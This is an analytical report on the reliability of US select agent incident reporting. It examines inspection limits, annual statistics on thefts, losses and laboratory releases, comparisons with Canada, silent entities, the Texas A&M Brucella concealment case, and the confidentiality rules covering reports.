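Inspectors can compare a registered entity's reports with the records it must keep, which include visitor entry records, accounts of animals used in the work and an inventory of its agents. HHS OIG notes that inspectors may themselves identify thefts, losses and releases during a visit. An entity that refuses inspectors access without a reasonable justification may face suspension.

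Inspections work best for finding unreported losses. If the inventory lists 12 vials and the freezer contains 11, the inspector has found either an unreported loss or a clerical error. But this check requires an accurate inventory, and record-keeping accounted for about 13 percent of citations both in 2013–2015 and in 2019–2023. An early audit, HHS OIG's *Summary Report on Universities' Compliance With Select Agent Regulations*, found that 11 of 15 universities had weak controls in at least one area, such as inventory or access records.

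A dishonest employee could also defeat the check by taking a vial and deleting its entry. Bacteria and viruses multiply, so a thief could take a drop, grow more elsewhere and leave every vial in place, much as someone could copy model weights.

The check is much weaker for releases, which were 84 percent of reports from 2013 to 2015. If the technician tells the Responsible Official, she probably leaves a medical record that an inspector could compare with Form 3, but if she washes the wound and tells nobody, the inspector has nothing to compare. Entities' internal inspections, which HHS OIG describes as a critical safeguard, rely on the same records.

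Sometimes the entity doesn't know that it has had an incident. In May 2015 the Department of Defense acknowledged that one of its laboratories had accidentally shipped live anthrax bacteria. *High-Containment Laboratories*, a report by the congressional audit office GAO, recommended that APHIS define inactivation (killing an agent before staff handle it as harmless) consistently across the program, partly to learn whether laboratories properly identify when it fails. If staff wrongly believe a sample is dead, they will record it as dead, and an inspector who reads the records will probably believe it too.

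Unannounced inspections give facilities less time to tidy their files. None of the 206 inspections in 2021 was unannounced, and only four of 198 were in 2022, but the share rose to 41 percent in 2023 and 62 percent in the first seven months of 2024. It's not clear how much more unannounced inspections find. In 2013–2015, the median renewal inspection produced 22 citations when unannounced and 13 when announced, but only 11 renewal inspections were unannounced. For verification inspections, the median was 9 citations when unannounced and 14 when announced.

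The regulator inspects few of the unregistered hospital and diagnostic laboratories that filed 190 of the 273 release reports in 2024. Every type of inspection in the annual report is for entities that are registered or have applied to be.

The 40 or fewer citations under the reporting rule are therefore weak evidence of full reporting, because the number would also be low if inspectors had no way to find an unreported needlestick. CDC officials don't seem to have found the number reassuring, since they still told HHS OIG that entities with no reports might be underreporting.

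## What the published statistics show

The public gets figures on thefts, losses and releases from two annual reports. The 2002 bioterrorism act requires the health and agriculture departments to report to Congress every year on the number and nature of the notifications they receive. In 2016 the Federal Select Agent Program began publishing an annual report on all its work. The reports to Congress have been harder to obtain. CDC (2017) released those for 2003 to 2015 after a freedom of information request, and the activist group Judicial Watch used another such request to get USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021), which covers 2020.

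The reports to Congress usually break releases down by cause, but the one for 2020 does not include the number of registered entities or approved people. The annual report for 2024 includes both numbers but gives only examples of causes. Calculating a yearly rate of needlesticks per worker would therefore require combining the two kinds of report.

The program usually publishes its annual report in the second half of the following year. The one for 2024 came out on 10 September 2025, and by July 2026 the program had not listed one for 2025.

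### Yearly counts

The table covers 2003 to 2015, 2020 and 2024. The first report to Congress pooled almost four years.

| Period | Thefts | Loss reports | Release reports | Releases, registered entities | Releases, unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2003–2006 | 0 | 28 | 46 | not given | not given |
| 2007 | 0 | 9 | 58 | not given | not given |
| 2008 | 0 | 13 | 103 | not given | not given |
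| 2009 | 0 | 17 | 196 | not given | at least 102 |
| 2010 | 0 | 25 | 250 | not given | at least 153 |
| 2011 | 0 | 12 | 235 | 111 | 124 |
| 2012 | 0 | 9 | 238 | 110 | 128 |
| 2013 | 0 | 20 | 199 | 107 | 92 |
| 2014 | 0 | 10 | 185 | 93 | 92 |
| 2015 | 0 | 12 | 233 | 90 | 111 |
| 2020 | 0 | 13 | 158 | 69 | 89 |
| 2024 | 0 | 9 | 273 | 83 | 190 |

The split for 2015 covers only the 201 releases the departments accepted as meeting the legal definition, and the split for 2014 assumes that registered entities filed all ten loss reports. For 2009 and 2010, the departments counted unregistered laboratories for only one kind of release, work outside a safety cabinet. The program published annual reports for the years the table omits. Its preliminary count of 666 release reports for 2015 to 2017 implies about 430 for 2016 and 2017 together, close to the rate in the preceding years.

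Most loss reports turn out to be the result of recordkeeping or accounting errors. In 2010, investigators attributed 23 of 25 loss reports to such errors. Between 2003 and 2006, three entities could not account for infected mice, and investigators concluded that other mice in the cage had eaten them or that staff had sterilized them along with the bedding. In another case, the FBI traced a missing shipment to Belgium, where someone had incinerated it.

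### Shifting definitions

The departments changed what they counted as a loss between 2013 and 2014. In 2013 entities reported 20 losses. Investigators attributed 18 to recordkeeping or accounting errors and confirmed only two: a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever, and a patient sample that never reached the laboratory that was to test it for tularemia. In 2014 entities reported ten losses, and the departments counted all ten, although staff had thrown away six of the samples by mistake and miscounted the other four. The number of accepted losses therefore rose from two to ten while the number of reports halved.

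The change for releases was larger. In its early reports to Congress, the government called a release "confirmed" only if a worker or an animal fell ill. It counted one such release in 2011, none in 2012 and two in 2013, one of which involved a worker whose blood tests showed an infection before any symptoms. For 2014 the departments dropped the word "confirmed" and counted all 168 releases that met the legal definition.

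The government has also treated reports that do not meet the definition differently from year to year. In 2008 entities sent in 154 forms, and the departments removed 38 of them before reporting 116 to Congress. In 2015 the departments included such reports in the headline number of 233, then set aside 32 spills that had stayed behind the primary barriers, leaving 201. The 2024 annual report counts all reports in its total of 273, including 42 releases with little or no risk of exposure. The closest 2015 figure for comparison with that total is therefore 233, not 201.

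Any trend has to be based on the number of reports received, because the government has defined reports more consistently than confirmed incidents. But that number depends heavily on who knows they have to report.

### Why reports rose after 2004

A CDC analysis of 2004 to 2010 lists 727 reports, with no thefts and 11 laboratory infections. Morse's figure of one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers comes from this analysis. Laboratories filed 16 reports in 2004 and 269 in 2010. The report to Congress for 2010 includes 275 reports, five of which did not qualify, and the remaining 270 nearly match the CDC count.

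The breakdown by cause suggests that accidents did not become 17 times as common in six years. Most of the rise between 2008 and 2010 seems to come from hospital and diagnostic laboratories that had begun to file reports. Their staff had presumably been opening dangerous samples on ordinary benches for years. In 2008, 35 of the 103 releases that CDC lists happened while people worked with samples that might contain a select agent, such as bacteria cultured from a patient. In 2010, 203 of the 250 releases involved work outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment, and unregistered laboratories reported 153 of those. All other kinds of release fell from 68 to 47. The categories changed between the two years, so this comparison is rough.

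Infection counts support the same conclusion. The number of infected workers barely changed while the number of reports rose greatly, and an illness is harder to overlook than a spill.

| Period | Release reports | Infected workers | Reports per infected worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2003–2006 | 46 | 7 | 7 |
| 2007–2014 | 1,464 | 11 | 133 |

That is a little under two infected workers a year in the first period and a little over one in the second, while the yearly number of release reports rose about fifteenfold. The simplest explanation is that laboratories at first reported mostly accidents that had made someone ill, or could easily have done so, and later reported many more of the harmless ones. In the formula R = N × d × c + T, the shares that laboratories noticed and reported (d and c) rose, while N may have stayed much the same. In the first few years of any new reporting duty, including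 one for AI developers, the totals are likely to reflect mostly how many people know about the duty.

The infection figures also involve judgement, though less of it. In 2012 two laboratory workers at different sites developed antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever, a disease that people usually catch from livestock. The departments counted neither, because one had worked with vaccine strains and the other treated large animals outside work. In 2014 they counted a worker at a veterinary diagnostic laboratory who had antibodies to the same bacterium but never had symptoms. With one or two cases a year, one such decision can double or halve the total.

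Many of the infected workers did not know what they were handling. Between 2003 and 2006, three people caught tularemia because a laboratory had misidentified the strain and used it at biosafety level 2, and another caught brucellosis from a sample in a diagnostic laboratory before anyone had recognized the bacterium. The 2011 infection occurred at a private veterinary clinic, and two of the three workers infected in 2014 were at an unregistered veterinary teaching hospital. The only worker who fell ill in 2020 caught Q fever from infected animals and also worked at an unregistered institution.

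Infected animals can also be evidence of a release. In 2008, a cow from a brucellosis-free herd next to a facility that researched the disease tested positive in a routine check. The departments suspended the entity's research, and APHIS's investigators imposed a civil penalty of $425,000. This is one of the few reported releases in the published record that led to a large fine.

### 2024 in detail

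Laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases in 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program attributes eight of the losses to record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying material without updating the inventory. An entity recovered the ninth.

Registered entities filed 83 of the 273 release reports, and unregistered laboratories filed the other 190. The program agreed with the reporting laboratories that 42 of the releases posed minimal or no risk of exposure. The other 231 involved an exposure. In seven of these, the laboratory decided that nobody needed medical follow-up. In the remaining 224, laboratories provided 945 people with health services such as physical examinations, symptom monitoring, blood tests or preventive antibiotics. Nobody fell ill, and the program found no spread to other workers or outside a laboratory.

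The program also splits the 945 people by type of laboratory, but the numbers do not add up. It lists 69 people from 41 registered entities and 876 from 190 unregistered ones, or 231 entities in total. That is too many for 224 reports unless some entities filed jointly. But 231 is also the number of releases that involved an exposure, so the program probably counted reports, labelled them as entities, and left in the seven cases without medical follow-up. The 2020 breakdown does work as a count of institutions, since USDA and HHS attributed 122 releases to 25 registered and 77 unregistered entities.

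If this reading is right, all 190 reports from unregistered laboratories and 41 of the 83 from registered entities involved an exposure. The other 42 reports from registered entities would then account for all the low-risk releases. The program does not state this, but the inference fits how the two groups work. A registered laboratory may report a torn suit that exposed nobody, whereas hospital staff have usually handled a sample before they know what it is.

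Exposures in unregistered laboratories also involve more people, an average of 4.6 per exposure in 2024 compared with 1.7 in registered entities. A technician who pricks a finger is the only person exposed, while bacteria growing on an open plate may expose everyone who worked at that bench or nearby. As a result, unregistered laboratories accounted for 70 percent of the release reports but 93 percent of the people who received health services.

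### Rates for registered entities

Rates can be calculated for registered entities because the numbers of entities and approved people are known. The table uses the totals at the end of 2024. The figure of 41 exposures depends on the inference above.

| Event in 2024 | Count | Per entity (230) | Per 10,000 approved people (8,902) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release reports | 83 | 0.36 | 93 |
| Releases with an exposure | 41 | 0.18 | 46 |
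| People given health services | 69 | 0.30 | 78 |

An average registered entity would file a release report about once every three years and have an exposure about once every five or six. Leaving out low-risk releases halves the release rate, so two accurate figures for the same year could differ by a factor of two.

The rates are also uncertain because the counts are small. If releases happen independently and the true average is 83 a year, chance alone would produce between about 65 and 101 in 19 years out of 20. Chance could therefore easily explain the rise from 69 reports in 2020 to 83 in 2024. The rise among unregistered laboratories, from 89 to 190, is far too large to be due to chance, although the 2020 count may have been unusually low because of the pandemic.

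Comparisons over a longer period depend on the definition and the denominator.

| Year | Release reports, registered entities | Entities | Reports per entity | Reports per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 110 | over 400 | under 0.28 | under 84 |
| 2015 | 90 to 122 | 291 | 0.31 to 0.42 | not available |
| 2024 | 83 | 230 | 0.36 | 93 |

The range for 2015 depends on whether the count includes the 32 spills that stayed behind the barriers, which probably all came from registered entities. Including them turns a rise in the rate between 2015 and 2024 into a fall. It also makes the 2015 figure more comparable with 2024, but the fall, from 0.42 to 0.36, could easily be chance. The 2012 row uses Morse's figures of over 400 facilities and more than 13,171 individuals at the end of that year. From 2012 to 2024, reports rose by at least 30 percent per entity but perhaps by little more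 than 10 percent per person. The entities that left the program may have been small ones that rarely had accidents, which would raise the rate per entity even if no laboratory became less safe.

The number of approved people is a rough denominator too, since some work with select agents every day and others hardly at all. Some also work at more than one site, and the program counts 9,225 approvals for 8,902 people. Universities hold 38 percent of the approvals and federal laboratories 30 percent, but the annual report doesn't split releases by type of institution, so readers can't tell which have more releases per person.

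### Why the other 190 reports have no rate

The 190 reports from unregistered laboratories make up most of the 2024 total, but nobody can turn them into a rate in the same way because the program has no list of the institutions that might have filed one. Any hospital, veterinary clinic or diagnostic laboratory in the country could receive a sample that contains a select agent, though most will not in a given year.

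None of the 230 registered entities filed the 190 reports, so these reports should not count toward the release rate for registered entities. Including them would give 273 releases, or 1.2 per entity, which is more than three times the real rate.

A possible substitute is the number of times laboratories identified a select agent in a sample, which they must also report. The Federal Select Agent Program received 1,484 such reports in 2024. Unregistered laboratories filed 23 percent of the reports sent to the CDC and 44 percent of those sent to APHIS, or roughly 360 in all. The 190 releases amount to about one for every two identifications by unregistered laboratories, or about one for every eight identifications overall.

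Neither number is very reliable. A hospital that sends a suspicious culture to a state laboratory may file the release report while the state laboratory files the identification, so the first ratio compares different groups. The second includes samples that registered laboratories handled with proper precautions from the start. Both leave out samples that nobody identified. The identification reports are also incomplete, because an exemption during the 2024 bird flu outbreak meant that laboratories filed fewer forms than they had findings.

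The right denominator would be the number of dangerous samples that unregistered laboratories opened, including the ones they mistook for something else. Hospitals could estimate this by checking stored samples, but such checks are not part of the reporting system.

The three *Brucella* species removed from the list in January 2025 made up 240 of the 1,391 identifications that the CDC received in 2024, or about one in six. Any fall in identifications in 2025 would therefore partly reflect the shorter list.

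### Counting by laboratory entry

The US Army's infectious disease institute, USAMRIID, divides incidents by the number of times someone enters a laboratory, a denominator closer to the actual risk. In 2010, it recorded a rate of 0.054 percent in its level 4 laboratories, or about 5 incidents per 10,000 entries.

The national program does not publish the number of laboratory entries, and may not have it, so any comparison with the Army's release rate depends on an assumed number. If each of the 8,902 approved people entered a laboratory 100 times in 2024, the 83 releases would come to 0.9 per 10,000 entries, about a sixth of the Army's rate for 2010. If each entered only 20 times, the rate would be 4.7, close to the Army's.

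The comparison is also flawed because the Army's institute records incidents for its own purposes and can include events that no rule requires it to report, while the national count covers only reportable releases. The institute's level 4 staff also wear full-body suits and work with viruses such as Ebola, so even minor faults get attention. A higher rate therefore wouldn't mean that the institute is less safe.

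### Canada's mandatory scheme

Canada has required laboratories to report incidents with human pathogens and toxins since December 2015, and its published figures include a denominator for every year. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier et al., 2024) covers the reports from 2016 to 2022. The Public Health Agency of Canada received 928 reports in that period and, after investigation, accepted 361 exposure incidents and 355 incidents without an exposure. In most of the incidents without an exposure, a laboratory had found or produced an agent it had no licence to hold.

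| Year | Active licences | Exposure incidents | Per 100 licences | Incidents without exposure | Per 100 licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 835 | 43 | 5.15 | 51 | 6.11 |
| 2017 | 905 | 42 | 4.64 | 63 | 6.96 |
| 2018 | 985 | 93 | 9.44 | 70 | 7.11 |
| 2019 | 996 | 61 | 6.12 | 63 | 6.33 |
| 2020 | 999 | 39 | 3.90 | 27 | 2.70 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 44 | 4.28 | 33 | 3.21 |
| 2022 | 1,048 | 39 | 3.72 | 48 | 4.58 |

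Over the whole period there were 5.3 exposure incidents per 100 licences a year. The American figure for 2024 was about 18 per 100 registered entities (41 exposures among 230), more than three times as high.

That doesn't mean Canadian laboratories are safer, because Canadian licences and American registrations are not comparable units. A Canadian licence can cover work with fairly ordinary bacteria like *Salmonella*, since the law applies to Risk Group 2 (moderate risk) and above, and many licence holders may be small. An American registered entity has 39 approved people on average and works with a short list of the most dangerous agents. A single American registration may also cover many laboratories.

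Canada's rates also vary widely from year to year. Exposure incidents more than doubled from 2017 to 2018 and fell by more than half by 2020. The agency revised its reporting form in March 2018 and added specific examples of human error, which Balbontin and colleagues think helped people recognize their own part in an incident. Human factors made up 13 percent of the causes laboratories gave in 2017 and 22 percent in 2018. A clearer form might also have prompted more reports, although this is a guess. The low figure for 2020 coincides with the pandemic, when many laboratories presumably did less work. The number of licences rose slightly that year, so a rate per licence can't show whether people had fewer accidents per hour or just worked fewer hours.

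The Canadian figures are more informative about severity than the American ones because Canada's form defines five grades, from negligible to catastrophic, while the American form lists four without defining them. Laboratories rated 84 percent of the exposure incidents as negligible or minor, two incidents as major and none as catastrophic. The ratings are still subjective, as the paper acknowledges, and the person who assigns them works for the laboratory where the incident happened.

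Infections were more common among exposed people in Canada than in the United States. Of the 781 people in the 361 Canadian incidents, 25 had a confirmed or suspected infection, or about 3 percent. None of the 945 people who received health services in the United States in 2024 were infected, compared with about 30 expected at the Canadian rate. Part of the difference probably comes from the definition of exposure. American laboratories count any contact they could reasonably anticipate, which includes many hospital staff who were in the room but never inhaled the agent. Canadian laboratories may also discover some exposures only because a worker falls ill, which would raise the infection rate.

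Canada received one report of theft between 2018 and 2022, the years for which the form recorded the type of incident. An institution filed it in 2019 after a student threatened to steal a biological agent. The agency asked for more details, found that no theft had occurred and removed the report from its count.

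## Laboratories that report nothing

From 2013 to 2015, 201 of the 275 registered entities that the CDC oversaw reported no thefts, losses or releases. HHS OIG gave this figure in its 2017 review and noted the CDC's concern that these entities might be riskier than those that reported regularly. If they are, the yearly totals leave out some of the most dangerous laboratories, though a laboratory that had no accidents would also report nothing.

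### How much silence to expect

The other 74 entities filed 341 reports in those three years, so the average across all 275 was 1.24. If every entity had the same chance of an event, events happened independently, and entities reported every event, the probability that an entity had none would be e^−m, where m is the average number of events per entity. With m = 1.24, about 29 percent of entities, or 80, would have filed no reports, but 73 percent filed none. The 2024 rate of 0.36 release reports per entity a year gives a similar expected share, 34 percent over three years.

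A small part of the gap arises because HHS OIG's 275 entities include 42 that were registered for only part of the period. Even if none of those 42 reported anything, 159 of the other 233, or 68 percent, also reported nothing.

Most of the gap must come from differences between entities, either in how many events they had or in how many they reported. Half of the 74 reporting entities filed no more than two reports each, so the other half filed at least 267 of the 341 reports, and one of them filed 56.

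The table shows how much silence various assumptions predict. All but the first are consistent with a total of about 341 reports.

| Assumption | Entities silent for three years |
|---|---|
| Every entity reports at the 2024 rate | 34% |
| Every entity reports at the 2013–2015 average | 29% |
| A third of entities have 3 laboratories, the rest have 9, and reports are proportional to laboratories | 33% |
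| 60 busy entities average 5.4 reports, 215 quiet ones average 0.08, and nobody hides anything | 72% |
| 75 entities average 4.5 reports, and 200 have just as many events but hide them all | 73% |
| Observed | 73% |

A threefold difference in size hardly matters. The 215 quiet entities in the fourth row would need to average one event every 37 years, a rate almost 70 times lower than that of the busy ones. That is believable for an institution that keeps a few vials in a freezer and rarely opens them, but hard to believe of 215 institutions. It is also hard to believe that 200 institutions would all conspire to hide their events, as the fifth row requires. Yet both rows fit the published figures, with a true total of 341 events in the fourth and about 1,250 in the fifth.

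The CDC could narrow the range with information it already holds. It knows how many laboratories and investigators each entity has, the biosafety level, and whether the entity uses its agents or only stores them. A large, active entity with no reports in three years deserves more suspicion than one that only stores its agents.

### The 2018 follow-up

The CDC asked HHS OIG to find out more, and HHS OIG published a survey of 21 entities in 2018. It started from 75 entities that had received a renewal inspection in 2015 and picked 22 that varied in size, type and enforcement history, so the sample was not random. One of the 22 had since left the program.

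Fourteen of the 21 laboratories had reported at least one event since they registered. The other seven had been registered for an average of 12 years and said they had never had an incident to report. HHS OIG found no evidence that any of the 21 were under-reporting.

The seven were smaller than the rest, averaging three laboratories compared with nine. Three of them worked at biosafety level 2 or below, compared with one of the 14 that had reported, and one of the seven only stored its agents. These facts make their explanation plausible. At the 2024 rate, an entity would have about one chance in 75 of going 12 years without a release report. At a third of that rate, roughly what would be expected for their size, the chance is about one in four.

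Four of the 14 reported nothing from 2013 to 2015, which would have put them among the 201, but they filed a report in some other year.

HHS OIG's finding of no evidence is weak support for the seven entities, though. HHS OIG did not verify their answers, and it can fine entities for failing to report, so an entity that had failed to report an incident had reason to give the same answer as an honest one. Its only check was whether CDC inspectors had cited any of the seven under the reporting rule from 2013 to 2015, and they had not. But inspectors made at most 40 such citations across all 275 entities, so seven typical entities would have received at most about one between them, and it is unsurprising that these seven received none. A better check would have compared the answers with medical records, blood tests and inventories.

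The survey is more useful on what might discourage reporting. Ten of the 21 entities named an actual or potential obstacle, and eight of the ten named fear of the consequences. Of those eight, five feared punishment, four feared damage to their reputation, and two had a more general worry (some gave more than one answer). Three entities complained that reporting was burdensome. Seven saw no obstacle.

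Three of the seven entities that had never reported feared punishment, compared with two of the 14 that had reported. All four entities that worried about their reputation had reported before. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but an entity that has reported without being fined might well worry less about punishment and more about its reputation.

One entity said that after the CDC put it on a corrective action plan over its paperwork, Congress requested parts of the inspection report. According to the entity, someone leaked those parts, and a reporter presented them as a major breach and a loss of agents.

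HHS OIG asked about potential obstacles as well as real ones, so fear of reporting does not show that anyone withheld a report. The most common suggestion, from 11 entities, was to make reporting non-punitive and ensure that staff know it, and a regulator could start there. One entity wanted employees to understand that only concealing an incident would put their jobs at risk.

### Texas A&M

Texas A&M University is the best-documented case of an entity that failed to report. Much of what follows comes from GAO's 2007 testimony to Congress, *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, for which GAO staff visited the university twice.

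On 9 February 2006 a researcher there helped clean a chamber used to turn bacteria into an aerosol, after an experiment with *Brucella*. She had a doctorate and long experience with tuberculosis, but no training in *Brucella* and no approval to work with it. Her loose-fitting safety glasses were adequate for tuberculosis work, but investigators concluded that the *Brucella* entered through her eyes.

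Nobody noticed the exposure at the time. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and recorded 47 departures from the rules, but they had no way of learning about it. The researcher fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor thought she had flu. When a specialist found an unidentified microorganism in her blood, she remembered the *Brucella* experiment. The state health laboratory confirmed the infection on 16 April 2006.

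The researcher told the university, which did not tell the CDC. That month, three other researchers tested positive for exposure to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, as the Dallas Morning News (2007) later reported. The university did not report those results either.

In November 2006 GAO staff met the university's key officials, including everyone who knew about these events, and asked whether any worker had ever been exposed to a select agent. The officials disclosed nothing. On a second visit in August 2007, the biosafety officer gave GAO his report on the *Brucella* infection. The report was dated 17 June 2006 but discussed incidents from 2007, and the university did not explain the discrepancy.

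The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin that monitored research on biological weapons agents, exposed the case. The group obtained the documents through a public information request under Texas law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. GAO describes the discovery as chance, because the group was reviewing unrelated records.

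Texas A&M reported the infection in April 2007, a year after the state laboratory had confirmed it. CDC inspectors arrived on 16 April, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). On 20 April the CDC ordered the university to stop its *Brucella* work in the affected laboratory and all aerosol experiments with select agents. On 30 June it extended the order to all select agent work on the campus. A CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*.

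The CDC then sent 18 investigators. CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) summarizes their 21-page report. Three vials were missing from one research group's stock, unapproved people had gained access to select agents at least seven times, and the CDC had not approved some of the experiments, including work with *Brucella*. The university didn't have permission to turn *Brucella* into an aerosol.

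An honest report to the CDC in April 2006 would therefore probably have revealed an unauthorized experiment and an unauthorized worker as well as the accident. An institution in that position has much more to lose by reporting than one whose technician pricks a finger during approved work. If other institutions respond to the same incentive, the accidents missing from the statistics are likely to be worse, on average, than the reported ones.

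University officials told the press they had believed they needed to report only confirmed illnesses. That might explain their silence about the three Q fever results, since a positive antibody test is not an illness. But the *Brucella* infection had made a researcher seriously ill and a state laboratory had confirmed it, so it was reportable even by that standard. The university accepted that it should have reported the infection sooner.

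The university had a better argument on Q fever. One of the workers with raised antibodies had recently come from a clinical laboratory in China where the bacterium was present, and another claimed an exposure many years earlier. The CDC thought the exposures had happened at Texas A&M. The university at first reported every raised antibody result it found afterwards, but stopped after deciding that an exposure counts only once symptoms appear. About half of the people who catch *Coxiella burnetii* never become ill, so this definition would miss their infections. CDC officials conceded that the terms needed clearer definitions but thought it unwise to wait for symptoms, because the delay could endanger a worker's life.

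In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, the largest fine HHS OIG had ever assessed under the select agent rules. The laboratories had been shut for seven months by then, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (2008). The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* reports that earlier fines had mostly ranged from $12,000 to $50,000 and that the university had proposed $10,000.

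It is hard to say how much of Texas A&M's $1 million fine was for failing to report. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins* lists 13 allegations, the last of which is failure to report occupational exposures. Most of the others concern approvals, training, security and record-keeping. Parties to these settlements deny liability, and HHS OIG made no finding that anyone hid the infection deliberately. The rules allowed fines of up to $500,000 per violation. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* reports that an HHS OIG spokesman counted more than a dozen violations, so the maximum fine would have exceeded $6 million.

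The official figures from those years showed none of this. For a congressional hearing on 4 October 2007, CDC (2007) published a fact sheet on four years of oversight at about 400 organizations. It listed no confirmed thefts or losses and three confirmed releases. In his opening statement (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Germs, Viruses, and Secrets*, 2008), the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, said that the CDC had received more than 100 incident reports over the same period, more than a third of them in 2007, and asked why incidents had risen so steeply. The Texas A&M case may be part of the answer. Other institutions had just seen a university lose its whole program, and some may have begun to report incidents they would previously have left unreported.

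### Four behaviours

In under two years, Texas A&M failed to notice an infection, misread or disputed what it had to report, kept a confirmed illness from the regulator, and then reported every raised antibody result until it decided to stop. Each behaviour affects the regulator's total, R = N × d × c + T, differently.

| Behaviour | Effect on the total | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | Lowers d (share noticed) | Routine blood tests, regular counts of stock |
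| Not recognizing a duty | Lowers c (share reported) | Clearer definitions, training |
| Concealing | Lowers c (share reported) | Outside checks, milder treatment of those who report |
| Reporting trivia for safety | Raises T (trivial reports) | A clear threshold, a separate category for minor events |

There is strong evidence that laboratories fail to notice incidents. GAO, citing the government's biosafety manual, reports that the event that caused a laboratory infection is often unknown. People realize that an exposure happened only after somebody falls ill. If nobody falls ill, or if a doctor diagnoses flu and the patient recovers, the exposure is never recorded. To notice missing stock, an institution depends on an accurate inventory. An entity that doesn't notice its accidents can therefore honestly tell a surveyor that it has had none.

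There is also good evidence that institutions fail to recognize their duty to report. Reports rose markedly after the program issued guidance in 2008, and the CDC attributes the increase to growing awareness of the rules. At Texas A&M, the biosafety officer was an industrial hygienist with no biosafety training. He was also the deputy to the Responsible Official and told GAO that he did not know what a deputy's duties were. HHS OIG found that nine of its 21 entities wanted better training or guidance on reporting. None of this is dishonest, although an institution that wants to avoid reporting may take advantage of an ambiguous definition.

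Concealment is much harder to measure because it leaves no trace when it succeeds. The *Brucella* infection is the clearest example in the public record, mainly because officials knew about a confirmed illness and did not mention it when GAO asked them directly. GAO's assistant director Sushil Sharma told the hearing that CDC inspectors depend on documents and honest reporting, according to CIDRAP News' *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs*. The case therefore came to light through a records request, not an inspection. GAO concluded that nobody knew whether Texas A&M was the whole problem or a small part of it.

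The motives for concealing incidents are well known. GAO listed bad publicity and scrutiny from research funders, which might suspend a grant or refuse the next one. It added that people generally blame the worker for a laboratory infection, so the worker has little reason to speak up either. Eight entities also described fear as an obstacle to reporting. The experts GAO consulted thought some form of personal anonymity would encourage reporting, and GAO pointed to a possible model in aviation, where authorities analyse accidents without attributing mistakes to individuals. Anonymity would probably encourage workers to report needlestick injuries, but it would do less where the institution itself has broken the rules, as Texas A&M had.

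The evidence that laboratories file trivial reports is mixed. The CDC classed 17 of the 341 reports from 2013 to 2015, only 5 percent, as "incidents". HHS OIG's examples include a worker who scraped a shin while swapping storage racks in a select agent laboratory, and a small dried spot under a culture tank at another entity, which might have come from a spill. The CDC graded all but one of the releases as at least a potential exposure. But by 2024, about half of the release reports from registered entities seem to have involved little or no risk of exposure. Entities may be filing more trivial reports, or the program may only have changed how it grades them.

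An entity that files a trivial report may be following the reporting rules rather than protecting itself. HHS OIG's notes on those rules explain that an entity should report a dropped plate, or an animal bite that did not break the skin, if either might have been a release. The entity that filed 56 reports in three years could be careless, very large or unusually conscientious, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

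## Who may see a report

Some entities that HHS OIG surveyed feared punishment for reporting, and others feared damage to their reputation. Keeping reports from the public can ease only the second fear, because the regulator that can punish a laboratory reads every report. "Confidential" reporting may mean any of four protections, and a system can provide one without the others.

### Four protections

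Four different protections could apply to the technician who pricked her finger while injecting a mouse. *Secrecy from the public* means that journalists, neighbours and competitors can't read the report about her. *Anonymity towards the regulator* means that the regulator learns about the needlestick but not who was injured. *Immunity from penalty* means that the regulator knows who was involved and promises not to punish them for what the report reveals, usually with exceptions for deliberate or reckless acts. *Protection of the employee* means that her employer may not dismiss or demote her for speaking up.

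The select agent program's only protection for people who report is secrecy from the public. Form 3 includes names, so the regulator knows whom to ask. The governing statute, *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* in the U.S. Code, allows fines of up to $250,000 on individuals, as well as fines on institutions. It has no clause that spares people who report or protects them from retaliation by employers. General whistleblower laws protect some laboratory workers, because they cover federal employees and many people who work for federal contractors and grant holders.

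### What the statute keeps secret

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers material that another statute protects. The 2002 bioterrorism act created such a protection for five kinds of record:

- registration and transfer paperwork
- the national database of who holds which agents
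- any part of a record that discloses a particular site's security measures
- any notification of a theft, loss or release
- any part of an inspection report that identifies an institution or its agents, if the agency determines that publication would endanger public health or safety

The protection for theft, loss and release notifications is unconditional. The agency does not have to show that publishing one would do harm, and the protection also covers copies with the names blacked out. The National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act* reproduces a matching provision for the Department of Agriculture.

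Congress, health authorities and sometimes the public still get information from the reports. Agencies may not use the provision to withhold anything from Congress. If a release threatens public health, the health secretary must alert state and local health authorities and, if necessary, the public. Since December 2022, when a federal laboratory reports a theft, loss or release, the secretary has also had to tell two congressional committees within 72 hours, naming the facility and describing what happened, and update them within 14 days. The annual report includes the incident only in its total.

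The provision also binds only federal agencies. A state university's own copy of a report may be open to a request under state law, which is how the Sunshine Project obtained the Texas A&M documents.

Congress seems to have wanted mainly to make dangerous stocks hard to find. The conference report, *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002* (House of Representatives, 2002), describes the exemption in the House bill as covering site-specific or identifying information about laboratories, agents and security mechanisms. The main goals it lists are prompt reporting of who possesses select agents, better security and a national database. They don't include encouraging laboratories to admit accidents, although the act required reports of theft, loss and release.

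The unconditional rule for notifications fits this purpose less well. If location had been the only worry, agencies could have released the notifications with names and places removed. Congress may have thought that the remaining details would identify a laboratory, or may not have considered redaction. In either case, any gain in candour was probably a side effect.

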